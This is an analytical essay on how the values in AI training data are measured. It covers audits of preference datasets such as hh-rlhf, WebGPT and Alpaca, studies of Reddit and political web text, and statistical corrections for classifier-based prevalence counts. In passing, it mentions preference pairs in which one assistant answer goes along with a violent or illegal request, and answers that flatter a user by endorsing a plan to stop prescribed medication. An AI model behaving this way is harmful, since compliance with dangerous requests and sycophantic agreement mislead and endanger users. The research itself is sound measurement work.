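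### What the classifier found in each dataset

| Category | WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 | hh-rlhf, chosen | hh-rlhf, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom/Knowledge | 78.17% | 66.56% | 33.84% | 33.71% |
| Information Seeking | 5.67% | 26.45% | 31.71% | 31.82% |
| Justice/Rights | 0.04% | 0.17% | 1.76% | 1.76% |
| Other four categories together | 16.12% | 6.82% | 32.69% | 32.71% |

Utility values make up 84% of WebGPT, 93% of Alpaca and 66% of hh-rlhf. These combined figures are safer to use than the separate figures for Information Seeking and Wisdom/Knowledge, because the line between those two categories depends on how urgent and specific a request seems. An exchange assigned to the wrong one of the two still counts as utility.

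The Justice row amounts to about eight exchanges in WebGPT, 90 in Alpaca and 3,000 in each half of hh-rlhf. Obi and colleagues argue that so few examples make it "virtually impossible" to capture the full variety of questions about justice and rights. That seems right for WebGPT and Alpaca. Three thousand examples could cover many of these questions if they were varied, but the audit did not measure how varied they are.

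The differences between the datasets largely follow from what their makers wanted. OpenAI collected WebGPT's questions to train a model that researches and explains things, so one would expect the dataset to contain a lot about knowledge. Anthropic wanted a model that was harmless as well as helpful, and hh-rlhf has by far the largest share outside the utility categories. WebGPT seems to contain little about justice, which would be a good reason for concern if someone trained an assistant on it alone, but it was made for a narrower purpose.

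The two halves of hh-rlhf are nearly identical, as one might expect, since both versions of a conversation begin with the same text. The hand labels for hh-rlhf differ from the classifier's results. They rank Information Seeking above Wisdom/Knowledge and include nearly twice as much Justice.

### Limits on reading the shares

The classifier processed at most 128 tokens of each item, probably the first hundred or so words, since software normally shortens a text by cutting off the end. Many conversations in hh-rlhf have several turns, and only the last answer differs between the chosen and rejected versions. If that answer comes after the cut, the classifier receives identical text for both versions and must give them the same label. For the same dataset, *Labels have Human Values* (Parappan and Henao, 2026) used a model that accepts 4,096 tokens because the conversations are long.

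The cut probably matters less for Alpaca and WebGPT when the question alone determines the category. But it makes the audit reflect what users ask more than how assistants answer. For example, the audit would miss a privacy warning at the end of a long technical explanation.

More seriously, the classifier learned its categories entirely from hh-rlhf. The F1 scores therefore apply to informal conversations, many of them provocative, and may not hold for Alpaca's neatly written instructions or WebGPT's researched answers. If the classifier learned to recognise justice from users who want to buy slaves or hit their dogs, it might well label a sober question about why some prisoners lose the right to vote as Wisdom/Knowledge. The 0.04% for WebGPT could reflect a real absence of such questions, a failure to recognise them, or some of each. Hand-labelling a few hundred exchanges from each of the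 other two datasets would have largely settled this.

Each exchange gets only one label, which adds to the uncertainty because a practical question about someone's rights may count only as a request for information.

Obi and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier captures only a basic conception of human values, derived from its training examples, and say that they never meant to give a definitive account of the values in the data. In their documentation, they also warn against treating the labels as absolutes, which they call "unnecessary quantification of human values", yet they report shares to a hundredth of a percentage point. Given the classifier's error rate, the utility share in hh-rlhf is better reported as "about two thirds" than as 65.55%.

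The datasets are also old for the field, and the companies may no longer use them, although Obi points out in The Next Web that the companies can still apply the technique to newer data. The audit is therefore better evidence about open datasets from that period than about the assistants people use now.

Researchers still use hh-rlhf. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) uses it and five other preference datasets to train models on one value at a time. For each of 66 values, a language model estimates the probability that a judge who held that value would prefer one answer, the other, or neither. Each pair of answers therefore gets 66 judgements, whereas the 2024 audit gave each version of the conversation a single category.

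### Later uses of the labels

Obi and colleagues released their labels and suggested that others might use them to train reward models. Parappan and Henao have done something similar. Their model predicts which of two answers a person preferred, and it receives the category of the exchange as an additional input. It scores both answers and converts the scores into a probability:

P(first answer preferred) = σ((r₁ − r₂) / u)

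The scores are r₁ and r₂, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range between 0 and 1. The model learns a separate temperature, u, for each category. A high temperature moves the prediction towards 50%, which suits categories where people's choices are hard to predict.

The model that used the categories picked the preferred answer 64% of the time, compared with 61% for a model that ignored them and 50% for guessing. Its probabilities were also better calibrated. When a model is well calibrated, predictions made with 70% confidence come true about 70% of the time. Parappan and Henao measured calibration with a slope that should equal 1. The average slope across the seven categories was 1.13 (slightly underconfident) for the model that ignored the categories and 1.00 for the model that used them, and the second model's slopes varied less between categories.

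This is modest evidence that the categories carry some information about people's preferences. How the model uses them also matters, because another method that only added the category's name to the text stayed at 61%. On two other datasets, Parappan and Henao replaced the value groups with random ones and found that performance fell, which suggests that the extra parameters alone did not produce the gains there. They report no such test for hh-rlhf, where it would be useful because the improvement was small.

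Their method also treats a label as the value perspective behind a person's judgement. Some of their other datasets include a written reason for each judgement, but the audit's labels describe only what an exchange is about, so they don't support this use. Someone comparing two answers about flu clinics may have preferred the politer one, but the label would still be Information Seeking.

Borah and colleagues used the labels to study models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. Their index measures how clearly these activations separate safe answers from unsafe ones. In an appendix, they calculate it for each of the seven categories. It is highest for Information Seeking, at 0.84, and lowest for Justice, at 0.59. After RLHF, the index fell by 0.01 for Information Seeking but by 0.10 for Justice and 0.11 for Empathy.

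Models handle justice poorly and their training data contain little of it, but the experiment cannot show that thescarcity causes the poor performance, because it did not vary the amount of training data on any value. Questions about justice may instead be harder to separate into safe and unsafe.

The measurement also has problems. The index requires both answers that uphold a value and answers that violate it, but the audit's labels do not distinguish between them. Borah and colleagues describe the labels as human-validated, although people labelled only 6,501 exchanges and checked another 500. The published numbers are also inconsistent. The index combines two measures of separation, and putting the values listed for them into the stated formula, with its default weights, gives Justice a higher score than Information Seeking. The table may list rescaled values, but as published, the ranking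 is too unreliable to support the audit's concern about rare values.

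## What other methods find in preference data and web text

Obi and colleagues gave each exchange one label from a fixed list. Arora and colleagues audited some of the same data by having a language model name every value expressed in each answer. Their counts need careful reading because the audit was a by-product of building training sets devoted to single values.

### Values extracted from each answer

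Arora and colleagues pooled four preference datasets: HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset from the 2024 audit; PKU-SafeRLHF, in which people judged answers with safety in mind; HelpSteer 2, in which people rated answers on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness; and UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated the answers. They used a small open model, Mistral-Instruct, to read each answer with its prompt and either list the values or reply that there were none. The model followed instructions that Huang and colleagues had written for Claude.

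The researchers then picked fifteen values from the Social, Protective and Personal groups of the taxonomy that Huang and colleagues extracted. For each value, they collected the pairs in which exactly one of the two answers expressed it. They left out the Practical and Epistemic groups, which come closest to utility values, so the counts below cannot be used to test the finding that utility values dominate.

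| Value | Pairs in which exactly one answer expresses it | Labels that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 66,509 | 38% |
| Honesty | 31,483 | 84% |
| Creativity | 30,779 | 73% |
| Curiosity | 15,758 | 54% |
| Fairness | 12,418 | 69% |
| Personalization | 11,598 | 82% |
| Engagement | 8,899 | 83% |
| Legality | 8,543 | 94% |
| Privacy | 6,425 | 77% |
| Open-mindedness | 5,826 | 78% |
| Humor | 5,211 | 80% |
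| Justice | 3,590 | 79% |
| Discretion | 2,628 | 63% |
| Deception | 1,780 | 97% |
| Violence | 637 | 99% |

A pair can appear in several rows, so the rows do not sum to the total number of pairs. The counts also omit every pair in which both answers express the value. If a user asks how to get over a friend's death, both answers will probably offer sympathy, so the pair is not counted under empathy. If a user asks whether child labour is ever acceptable, both answers may well appeal to justice, so the pair is not counted under justice. Empathy and justice are therefore probably more common in the data than in the table, but readers cannot tell from the table by how much. Arora and colleagues chart the full distribution for each dataset without giving figures, and describe empathy as one of the most prevalent values in existing preference data.

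To check the labels, they drew 100 examples for each value and showed each example to three annotators, along with the value the model had found and three distractors. Annotators could tick any number of values, or none. The right-hand column counts a label as confirmed if at least one annotator ticked it. Even by this lenient test, the average was 77%. For 46% of the examples, no value was ticked by all three annotators. The check covered only answers in which the model had found the value, so it cannot show how many cases of justice or empathy the model missed.

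Arora and colleagues think the result for empathy was poor because empathy is a "default" value of language models, so annotators tick it only when an answer shows more than usual. Huang and colleagues had the same difficulty. If this explanation is right, the model and the annotators applied different thresholds, and neither was simply wrong. For example, an answer might begin with "I'm sorry to hear you lost your job" and then list the documents needed for an unemployment claim. It contains some empathy, but whether that is enough to count depends on the definition.

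Honesty has a similar problem. The annotators' instructions gave, as an example of honesty, a text that mentions the assistant's limitations or capabilities. A stock disclaimer about being an AI meets that standard, so part of the honesty total may be boilerplate.

### Why empathy is rare in one audit and common in the other

Empathy tops the table above, but Empathy/Helpfulness accounts for about 6% of the exchanges that Obi and colleagues labelled by hand. Much of the difference probably comes from what each team labelled. Suppose a student writes that her mother has just died and asks how to postpone an exam. An annotator labelling the whole exchange might well choose Information Seeking, because she needs information. A model listing the values in the answer would probably include empathy, along with clarity or practicality. Empathy is mostly a way of answering, so it can appear with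 almost any topic, whereas justice usually comes up because the user raised it. Allowing only one label per exchange adds to the difference, because empathy is seldom the main point of a conversation.

Labelling errors, or at least different thresholds, also affect the counts. Multiplying each count by the share of labels that people confirmed reduces empathy from 66,509 pairs to about 25,000, roughly level with honesty, and justice from 3,590 to about 2,800. This adjustment is crude because it ignores cases the model missed, but it shows how much of empathy's lead depends on counting mild sympathy.

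Justice looks scarce in both audits, and their agreement is some evidence that it is, since the two methods have different weaknesses. But the extraction method exaggerates the scarcity, because a model that chooses its own names for values can label the same concern justice, fairness, equality or inclusivity, all of which Obi and colleagues group under Justice/Rights. Adding the fairness pairs raises the justice total from 3,590 pairs to as many as 16,000.

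After the crude adjustment, justice and fairness together come to at most 45% of the empathy count. The hand-labelled sample has 51% as many Justice exchanges as Empathy exchanges. These figures are close partly by luck, since three of the four datasets are different, but the two audits' results on the balance between these values seem closer than their headline figures.

Neither audit separates support that a user needed from flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to make this distinction for agreement with the user. They had a language model judge whether each claim in a conversation was valid, and then whether the answer endorsed or challenged it. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from HH-RLHF, of which 18,060 contained a claim to judge. If an answer warmly endorsed a user's plan to stop taking prescribed medication,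 an extraction audit would probably count it towards empathy, but this method would count it as inappropriate agreement.

### Annotators' reasons and differences between answers

Some datasets include annotators' reasons for their choices. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a keyword search through the reasons in HelpSteer 2, one of the four datasets above. Factual accuracy came up in 25.1% of the reasons and directness in 14.2%, but ethics in only 1.8% and fairness in 0.7%.

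The researchers ran the same search on survey answers from PRISM, which asked people more generally what they valued in AI systems, and found that fairness came up in 11.5% of answers. Keyword searches miss reasons phrased in other ways, and survey answers may be longer, but neither seems likely to explain a sixteenfold difference, especially as directness came up less often in the survey. People evidently think about fairness when asked about AI in general, but the conversations in HelpSteer 2 seldom gave them a reason to mention it.

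Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, start without a list of values. They convert the two answers in each pair into embeddings and subtract one from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each difference using only a few features (here about four out of 32). A language model describes each feature in words, based on the pairs where that feature is strongest, and the researchers keep the descriptions that also fit new pairs.

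They applied this to seven datasets, including the preference data for Tulu 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The features they highlight for HH-RLHF mostly concern how far the assistant engages with the request. In 24% of the data, one answer gives direct advice while the other asks a clarifying question. In 23%, one answer deflects or expresses uncertainty, and in 9%, one goes along with a violent or illegal request that the other refuses. These are selected examples, so the fact that none concerns justice is only weak evidence that the data lacks it. They do support the view that much of the difference between the two answers in a pair is in their manner.

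The answers in Community Alignment, a recent dataset from Meta, differ more in content, for example in whether they emphasise sustainability (13% of the data) or take an optimistic view (10%). Movva and colleagues think this is because of how Meta produced the answers.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested their suspicion that the usual way of collecting preference data, in which a model writes several answers independently, leaves some values out before people compare the answers. They generated sets of four answers to everyday prompts with 21 models. GPT-4o then judged whether any answer in a set leaned towards traditional values (religion and custom, as opposed to secular reasoning) or "survival" values (economic and physical security, as opposed to self-expression). On average, 15% of the sets included a traditional answer, and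 30% included a survival answer. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%.

Zhang and colleagues used this second approach to build Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. HH-RLHF has 169,352 comparisons by 115 people, all in English. The percentages for traditional and survival values come from the test prompts, not the finished dataset.

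Counting topics would miss this kind of gap. A dataset could contain thousands of questions about marriage but hardly any answers that take a traditional view of it, so annotators who held that view could rarely vote for it.

### Values in web text

No published study appears to have labelled a full pretraining corpus by human values. The closest work covers a single website or a narrower subject, such as politics.

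Researchers and developers often use Reddit posts as training data. In *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024) labelled posts and comments from 11,616 Reddit communities with Schwartz's ten values. Their paper gives the total as over six million in one place and nine million in another. For each value, one classifier estimated the probability that a post expressed it. If the probability exceeded one half, a second classifier judged whether the post was for or against the value. According to *Whose Values?* (2025), an earlier project labelled even more text, 11.4 million comments from 19,000 users, but Borenstein and colleagues point out that it recorded only whether a value was present.

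The communities for atheism and for religion both discuss tradition a great deal, but the average stance towards it is negative in both. Without the second classifier, which measures stance, the audit would have suggested that atheists favour tradition. The amount of value-laden text also varies widely between communities. It is high where people debate or tell emotional stories, as in the communities for political discussion and adoption, and low in those for identifying fish or growing crystals. A corpus's mix of sources could therefore greatly affect its value content.

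These results cannot show how common each value is on Reddit as a whole, let alone on the web. The researchers took at most 1,000 random examples from each large community, so small communities are overrepresented, and they dropped posts with fewer than ten upvotes. To test the classifier, they asked people to rank posts that it had scored high, medium and low for a value, because a random sample would have contained too few examples of any value. The classifier's rankings correlated with people's at 0.51, where 1 would be perfect. This is reasonable evidence that the classifier can order posts, but not that its totals are accurate. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) cites the Reddit study as one that depends on "counts that classification scores do not check."

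Even accurate counts would describe the text rather than the people who live where it comes from. Borenstein and colleagues compared Reddit communities for 32 countries with survey data on the same ten values and found an average correlation of -0.03, effectively zero. The match was better within the United States, where the communities of more religious states discussed tradition more, with a correlation of 0.63.

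The closest thing to a value audit of pretraining corpora is an audit of their political content. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled about a million English documents from four corpora, including those for Olmo 3, after excluding code and mathematics. They also sampled about 370,000 items from Olmo 3's fine-tuning and preference data. Two language models classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with one acting as tie-breaker.

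| Data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Olmo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Olmo 3, preference pairs | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Political text is rarer in Olmo 3's post-training data than in its pretraining data, but it leans further to the left. In a test on news articles, the classifier used to identify political text found only 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. The true shares of political text are therefore probably somewhat higher in both datasets, and the classifier may also understate the leftward lean.

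Political leaning overlaps with values but is a poor substitute for them. Many of the left-leaning documents concern minority rights or gender equality, which Obi and colleagues would presumably file under Justice/Rights. Right-leaning documents often concern taxation, gun laws or Christianity, and Christianity has no obvious place in the seven categories. A eulogy for a grandmother or a guide to caring for a parent with dementia expresses values without leaning either way. Ceron and colleagues would count both as neutral, so the share of documents that express some value could be far higher than these figures.

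An audit that excludes web text misses most of the text that could affect a model's answers to moral questions. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) describes a search of OLMo 2's training data for phrases that matched the model's answers to such questions. For answers in English, more than 90% of the matching documents came from a general web crawl. That share may mostly reflect the size of the crawl, and a matching phrase does not show that a document influenced the answer.

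### What makes a pretraining audit hard

Large corpora run to trillions of tokens, but an auditor can draw a random sample, as Ceron and colleagues' work shows. A few hundred thousand documents are enough to estimate shares precisely if the labels are right, so size is not the main obstacle.

Getting the labels right is much harder. Yeste and Rosso call signals of value in text "indirect, sparse, and diffuse", and studies disagree about whether people or models are better at spotting them. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) reports that language models found moral content that human annotators had missed, and that an independent expert agreed with the models in most of the disputed cases. But the expert reviewed only posts in which the models had found much more than the annotators had, so the review could not show whether models also miss content that annotators find. Skórski (2025), in *The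 Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, found that prompted models overlooked much of the moral content and that classifiers trained for the task did better. But Chen and colleagues' prompting method outperformed trained classifiers across several datasets. Until someone explains these differences, two competent teams could audit the same corpus and report very different amounts of moral content.

Web pages also lack the structure that makes a chat easy to label. In a chat, the auditor can ask what values the assistant's answer supports. A news report on a hate-crime trial may quote the defendant, the victim's family and the judge without taking a position, and a forum thread may contain twenty people arguing. The auditor has to decide whether to label the page, the paragraph or the speaker. Ceron and colleagues label whole documents, which is workable for political leaning but would obscure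 conflicts between values on the same page.

Researchers also have to choose whether to count repeated text once or every time it appears. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that more than half of the documents in several popular corpora have at least one duplicate. Counting every copy describes what the model trains on, while counting each text once describes the range of what people wrote. Privacy, for example, could look like a major concern if every copy of a widely used privacy notice is counted, and a minor one if the notice is counted only once.

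The seven categories from the 2024 audit would also need changing for web text. Information Seeking describes what a user wants, and most web pages don't contain a user's request. If an auditor applied the list unchanged, encyclopedia articles, product manuals and patents would probably all be labeled Wisdom/Knowledge, and utility values would dominate the corpus almost by definition.

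## From machine labels to reliable shares

Most of the shares in the 2024 audit come from labels that a classifier assigned. Counting such labels usually gives a biased estimate of a value's true share, or prevalence, even when the classifier is nearly always right. This is because the labels it misses rarely cancel out the ones it assigns by mistake.

Two rates describe these errors for each value. The true positive rate (tpr), also called recall, is the share of items expressing the value that the classifier labels with it. The false positive rate (fpr) is the share of all other items that the classifier labels with the value.

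Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations concern justice, and a classifier has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. It finds 90 of the 100, but it also wrongly labels 198 of the other 9,900 as concerning justice. The count is 288, nearly three times the true number, even though the classifier labels about 98% of conversations correctly. Rare values are especially prone to overcounting because so many other items could be mislabeled. With a common value, missed labels can outnumber false ones, making the count too low.

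### How errors shrink a difference between groups

Comparisons between groups have a further problem. In *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, Yeste and Rosso give the example of a value that appears in 14% of sentences in party manifestos and 6% in news articles. Their imagined classifier has a true positive rate of 0.50 and a false positive rate of 0.05 in both groups.

| | Manifestos | News |
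|---|---|---|
| True share | 14% | 6% |
| Labelled correctly (half of the true share) | 7% | 3% |
| Labelled by mistake (5% of the rest) | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| Count | 11.3% | 7.7% |

The average of the two counts is 9.5%, close to the true average of 10%, so the total looks fine. But the gap between manifestos and news has shrunk from 8 points to 3.6. A little algebra shows why:

count = tpr × share + fpr × (1 − share) = fpr + (tpr − fpr) × share

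The fpr is the same for both groups, so subtracting one count from the other cancels it and leaves the true gap multiplied by tpr − fpr, here 0.45. An auditor who compares two datasets, or the chosen and rejected answers in one dataset, may therefore find little difference when the true difference is substantial.

Solving the same equation for the share gives a correction:

share = (count − fpr) / (tpr − fpr)

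For manifestos, this is (11.3 − 5) / 0.45 = 14%, and for news it is (7.7 − 5) / 0.45 = 6%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen in 1978 and applies it to labels from language models.

The auditor has to estimate both rates from items that people have labelled, and dividing by tpr − fpr magnifies any errors in those estimates. In the example, misjudging the fpr by one point moves the corrected share by about two points. If tpr − fpr were only 0.1, the same mistake would move it by nearly ten points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns about small denominators.

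The formula also returns a negative share whenever the count is lower than the estimated fpr. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a model that classifies pairs of comments on a scientific paper as similar or dissimilar. In a test, the model wrongly matched 3.2% of the dissimilar pairs, so the researchers set the corrected share to zero wherever the raw count was below 3.2%.

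### Several categories at once

With more than two categories, it matters which category the classifier confuses with which. Researchers record this in a confusion matrix, M, in which each column describes the items that truly belong to one category and shows how the classifier spreads them across all the labels. If **p** is the list of true shares and **c** the list of counts, then

**c** = M**p**, and so **p** = M⁻¹**c**

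Take three categories with invented error rates. The classifier labels 70% of justice exchanges as justice, along with 0.5% of utility exchanges and 1% of everything else. If the true shares are 3%, 66% and 31%, the count for justice is

0.70 × 3% + 0.005 × 66% + 0.01 × 31% = 2.7%

The other two categories each give a similar equation. The auditor knows the counts and the error rates, and solves the three equations together for the true shares.

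The solution can again include negative shares. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) lists several remedies, such as setting negative shares to zero and rescaling the rest, or searching only among valid shares. A bigger difficulty for value audits is the amount of labelled data they need. Seven categories need a matrix of 49 rates, and if Obi and colleagues used their held-out data, they would have to estimate the seven rates for justice from around 40 test exchanges.

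### The threshold decides the total

A classifier usually gives each item a probability, and a threshold turns that probability into a yes or a no. Suppose it gives each of 100 sentences a 30% chance of expressing security. If these probabilities are accurate, about 30 of the sentences express security, but a threshold of 0.5 counts none of the 100 and a threshold of 0.25 counts all of them.

Yeste and Rosso measured the size of this effect on real text. They used news articles and party manifestos in nine languages, translated into English, which experts had labelled with Schwartz's 19 values. Their main classifier combines three versions of DeBERTa, a fairly small language model similar to RoBERTa. It performs about as well on the English text as the best entries in a public competition. They trained it on one part of the data, chose thresholds and corrections using a second, and compared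 its counts with the experts' labels on the remaining 14,569 sentences.

The default threshold of 0.5 undercounted mentions of values by 39%. The threshold that maximised macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for all the values), which researchers often choose, overcounted them by 28%. Such tuning can greatly improve the labelling of single sentences. In their study of higher-order values, Yeste and Rosso used it to raise macro-F1 from 0.41 to 0.57 on one pair of broad categories.

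Tuning the threshold for F1 inflates the count because F1 ignores sentences correctly left unlabelled, so when a value is rare, a classifier can improve its score by labelling too many sentences. The tuned threshold in the experiment was between 0.23 and 0.29, and only about a fifth of the sentences with probabilities in that range expressed the value.

Prevalence-matched thresholds brought the total within 1% of the experts' count. To set one, the auditor finds how often people assigned a value in the labelled sample, say 3% of sentences, and chooses the threshold at which the classifier also labels 3% of that sample. Missed and false labels then cancel out. The auditor keeps the threshold fixed for new text, so a corpus that expresses the value more often still gets a higher count. Macro-F1 was practically the same for prevalence-matched and F1-tuned thresholds (0.336 and 0.335), so the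 usual benchmark score did not reveal that the F1-tuned thresholds overcounted by 28%.

Another option is to skip labels and average the probabilities, which would give the correct 30% in the example above. This requires good calibration, because small errors add up. The total from the raw probabilities was 14% too high. It was almost exactly right after Platt scaling, a simple adjustment that makes the probabilities match observed frequencies in the labelled sample.

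These successes were easier to achieve because the test sentences closely resembled the labelled sample. Assuming that each value was as common in the test sentences as in the sample gave an average error of 0.27 points per value, compared with 0.21 for the classifier with prevalence-matched thresholds. For single languages, where the test sentences resembled the sample less closely, those thresholds gave totals that were off by 16.5% on average and by as much as 45%.

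### Right totals, wrong comparisons

Yeste and Rosso also checked whether each method preserved the differences between manifestos and news, and between the nine languages. In the last two columns below, 1 means the differences kept their true size on average, 0.5 means they shrank by half, and 2 means they doubled.

| Method | Total mentions of values | Manifestos and news | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
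| Threshold of 0.5 | 39% too few | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Threshold tuned for macro-F1 | 28% too many | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| Prevalence-matched thresholds | Within 1% | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Averages of calibrated probabilities | Within 1% | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Counts adjusted for error rates (four versions) | Within 4% | 2.6 to 3.9 | 1.6 to 2.0 |

The adjusted counts did surprisingly badly, given that they use the correction derived above or a close variant of it. For one value, concern for the welfare of all people, the experts found a difference of 10.2 points between manifestos and news, but one version of the adjustment gave a difference of 30.4 points.

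The formula assumes that the classifier makes errors at the same rates in every group, but here the rates differed. Among sentences that did not express this concern, the classifier wrongly labelled 8.1% of those in manifestos as expressing it, but only 2.8% of those in news. It is probably responding to the general style of manifestos, which mention helping people even in sentences where the experts saw no such value.

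If the false positive rate in the earlier example were 9% in manifestos and still 5% in news, the counts would be 14.7% and 7.7%. The gap would be 7 points, which happens to be close to the true 8. An auditor who measured the error rates on a sample made up mostly of news would still divide the gap by about 0.45, increasing it to about 16 points.

Prevalence-matched thresholds did well on manifestos and news through the same kind of luck. Extra false labels in manifestos widened the gap by about as much as the other errors narrowed it, and these errors may not cancel in another corpus. Measuring error rates separately in each group removes the bias on average, but the groups were too small for precise rates. With that method, the researchers detected none of the nine differences between manifestos and news that were statistically significant in the experts' labels.

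### Labels from a language model

Many auditors now prompt a language model to assign the labels instead of training a classifier. Yeste and Rosso tried this with Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google. With labelled examples in the prompt, it overcounted mentions of values by 86%, or by 61% when a separate step first filtered out sentences that seemed to express none. After fine-tuning on the experts' labels, it undercounted them by 54%.

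The prompted model also got the direction of one difference wrong. The experts found stimulation (novelty and challenge) in 6.9% of manifesto sentences and 2.1% of news sentences, while Gemma with the filter found it in 1.7% and 4.9%.

A larger model would not necessarily do better. In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026), the same researchers tested models with 12 to 123 billion parameters on this corpus, giving them definitions of the values but no labelled examples. The best reached a macro-F1 of 0.241, against 0.314 for the best trained classifier. That study did not compare counts, and the classifier had the advantage of training on similar text. The best language models available now are far stronger than those in either study and might well do better, but their counts should still be checked against human labels.

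The same caution applies to Arora and colleagues' counts from Mistral-Instruct. The rough adjustment in the previous section only multiplied them by precision. A full correction also divides by recall, so the adjusted counts are too low wherever the model missed cases.

### Correcting each group with its own sample

Prediction-powered inference avoids the assumption that error rates are the same everywhere. People label a sample from each group, and the auditor runs the classifier on both the sample and the whole group. The estimate for a group is then

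classifier's share in the whole group + (people's share in the sample − classifier's share in the sample)

Suppose the classifier labels 11.3% of all manifesto sentences. In the sample of manifestos, it labels 12% of sentences and people label 15%, so the classifier's share is 3 points too low. The corrected estimate for all manifestos is 11.3 + 3 = 14.3%. This method requires only the classifier's net error in that group, not separate estimates of its true and false positive rates, but the sample must represent the group.

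The formula can also be written as the share people found in the sample plus a correction from the classifier, which is the share it found in the whole group minus the share it found in the sample. If the sample contains unusually many sentences about security, the classifier will probably find a larger share there than in the whole group, and the correction will then lower the estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a refinement that multiplies the correction by a number, λ, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. When λ is 0, the estimate ignores the classifier.

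The experts' labels contained 126 statistically significant differences between languages. Prediction-powered inference with calibrated probabilities detected 86% of them, compared with 49% for prevalence-matched counts and 74% for the human labels alone. Its average error across all the language comparisons was 0.94 points, compared with 1.29 for the counts.

The 86% result required about 58 annotated documents per language. With about 22 documents, or about 630 sentences, the method was overall as accurate as counting and detected more of the significant differences (60% against 51%). With about six documents, it did worse than counting. Yeste and Rosso therefore recommend the method when an auditor has about 20 or more annotated documents for every group.

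With fewer, they suggest measuring how much differences shrink in the labelled data and dividing by that factor. If counted differences are typically 0.58 of their true size, a counted difference of 3 points becomes about 5. This restores the average size of differences but magnifies the noise in small ones. The factor has to come from the same kind of comparison as the one being corrected, since a factor measured between languages inflated the differences between manifestos and news by about half.

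Auditors of chat data cannot adopt the figure of 20 documents directly, because an article contains many sentences, while each conversation in the 2024 audit has a single label. Measuring rare values would require a large sample. If 3% of exchanges concern justice, a random sample of 600 would contain about 18 such exchanges, and the estimated share would have a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points.

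### How much of hh-rlhf is about justice?

The 2024 audit gives two figures for justice in the same dataset. Annotators assigned Justice/Rights to 203 of 6,501 exchanges (3.12%), while the classifier assigned it to 1.76% of the full dataset. If the hand-labelled exchanges are a simple random sample, the margin of error is about 0.4 points, so the true share should be between 2.7% and 3.5%. Chance cannot plausibly explain the gap, because a true share of 1.76% would put about 114 such exchanges in the sample on average, not 203.

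How the researchers drew the sample therefore matters a lot. Obi and colleagues say only that they used "random sampling", and not whether they drew from the chosen versions of conversations, the rejected versions or both. This probably makes little difference, because the classifier found 1.76% in each.

The classifier's measured errors do not explain the gap either. The ratio of its count to the true number equals recall divided by precision. Its F1 score for Justice on held-out exchanges was 0.883, which means the ratio could be no lower than 0.79, the value when precision is perfect. At that ratio, a true share of 3.12% would be measured as about 2.5%. Training also emphasized rare categories, which would normally make the classifier assign Justice too often rather than too rarely.

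The same reasoning works in reverse. If the classifier performs as well on the full dataset as it did on the held-out exchanges, a count of 1.76% implies a true share between about 1.4% and 2.2%. That range does not overlap with the 2.7% to 3.5% from the hand labels, so something in the audit is probably off. There are at least three candidates:

- The sample may contain more justice than the dataset as a whole, for instance if it came mainly from a part with more provocative conversations.
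- The text may have differed in form. If the annotators labelled short exchanges and the classifier later processed long conversations cut off at 128 tokens, its test score would not apply to the full dataset.
- The F1 score may be too high. It depends on only about 40 justice exchanges, and the researchers mention no separate data for deciding when to stop training, so they may have used the held-out exchanges for that too. The two ranges would just meet if the real score were about 0.79.

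A new random sample of 2,000 exchanges would probably show which figure is right. It should contain about 35 exchanges on justice if the classifier's figure is right and about 62 if the figure from hand labels is.

Until someone does this, the hand-labelled figure seems the better estimate, provided the sample was random. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) points out that a random labelled sample already gives an unbiased estimate of a total, and that a classifier only makes the estimate more precise. With 6,501 labelled exchanges, a classifier could add little precision.

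Justice is rare in hh-rlhf by all of these figures, the highest of which is only 3.5%. But the estimate of how rare it is depends on the method. Utility values are 22 times as common as justice according to the hand labels and 37 times as common according to the classifier. The two methods nearly agree on the utility values themselves, at 68% and 66%. A difference of one or two percentage points hardly affects a category that large, but it can nearly double or halve a small one.

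### WebGPT and Alpaca

The other two datasets have no hand labels to compare with the classifier's counts of 0.04% and 0.17%. The figures suggest that its error rates on them differ from those on hh-rlhf, so correcting the counts with the hh-rlhf rates would probably be unreliable. If precision and recall for Justice were both about 0.88 on the held-out hh-rlhf exchanges, the fpr there was about 0.4%. That is ten times the count for WebGPT, so the corrected share would be negative. The classifier evidently assigns Justice by mistake less often on WebGPT than on hh-rlhf, and its tpr may well be lower too.

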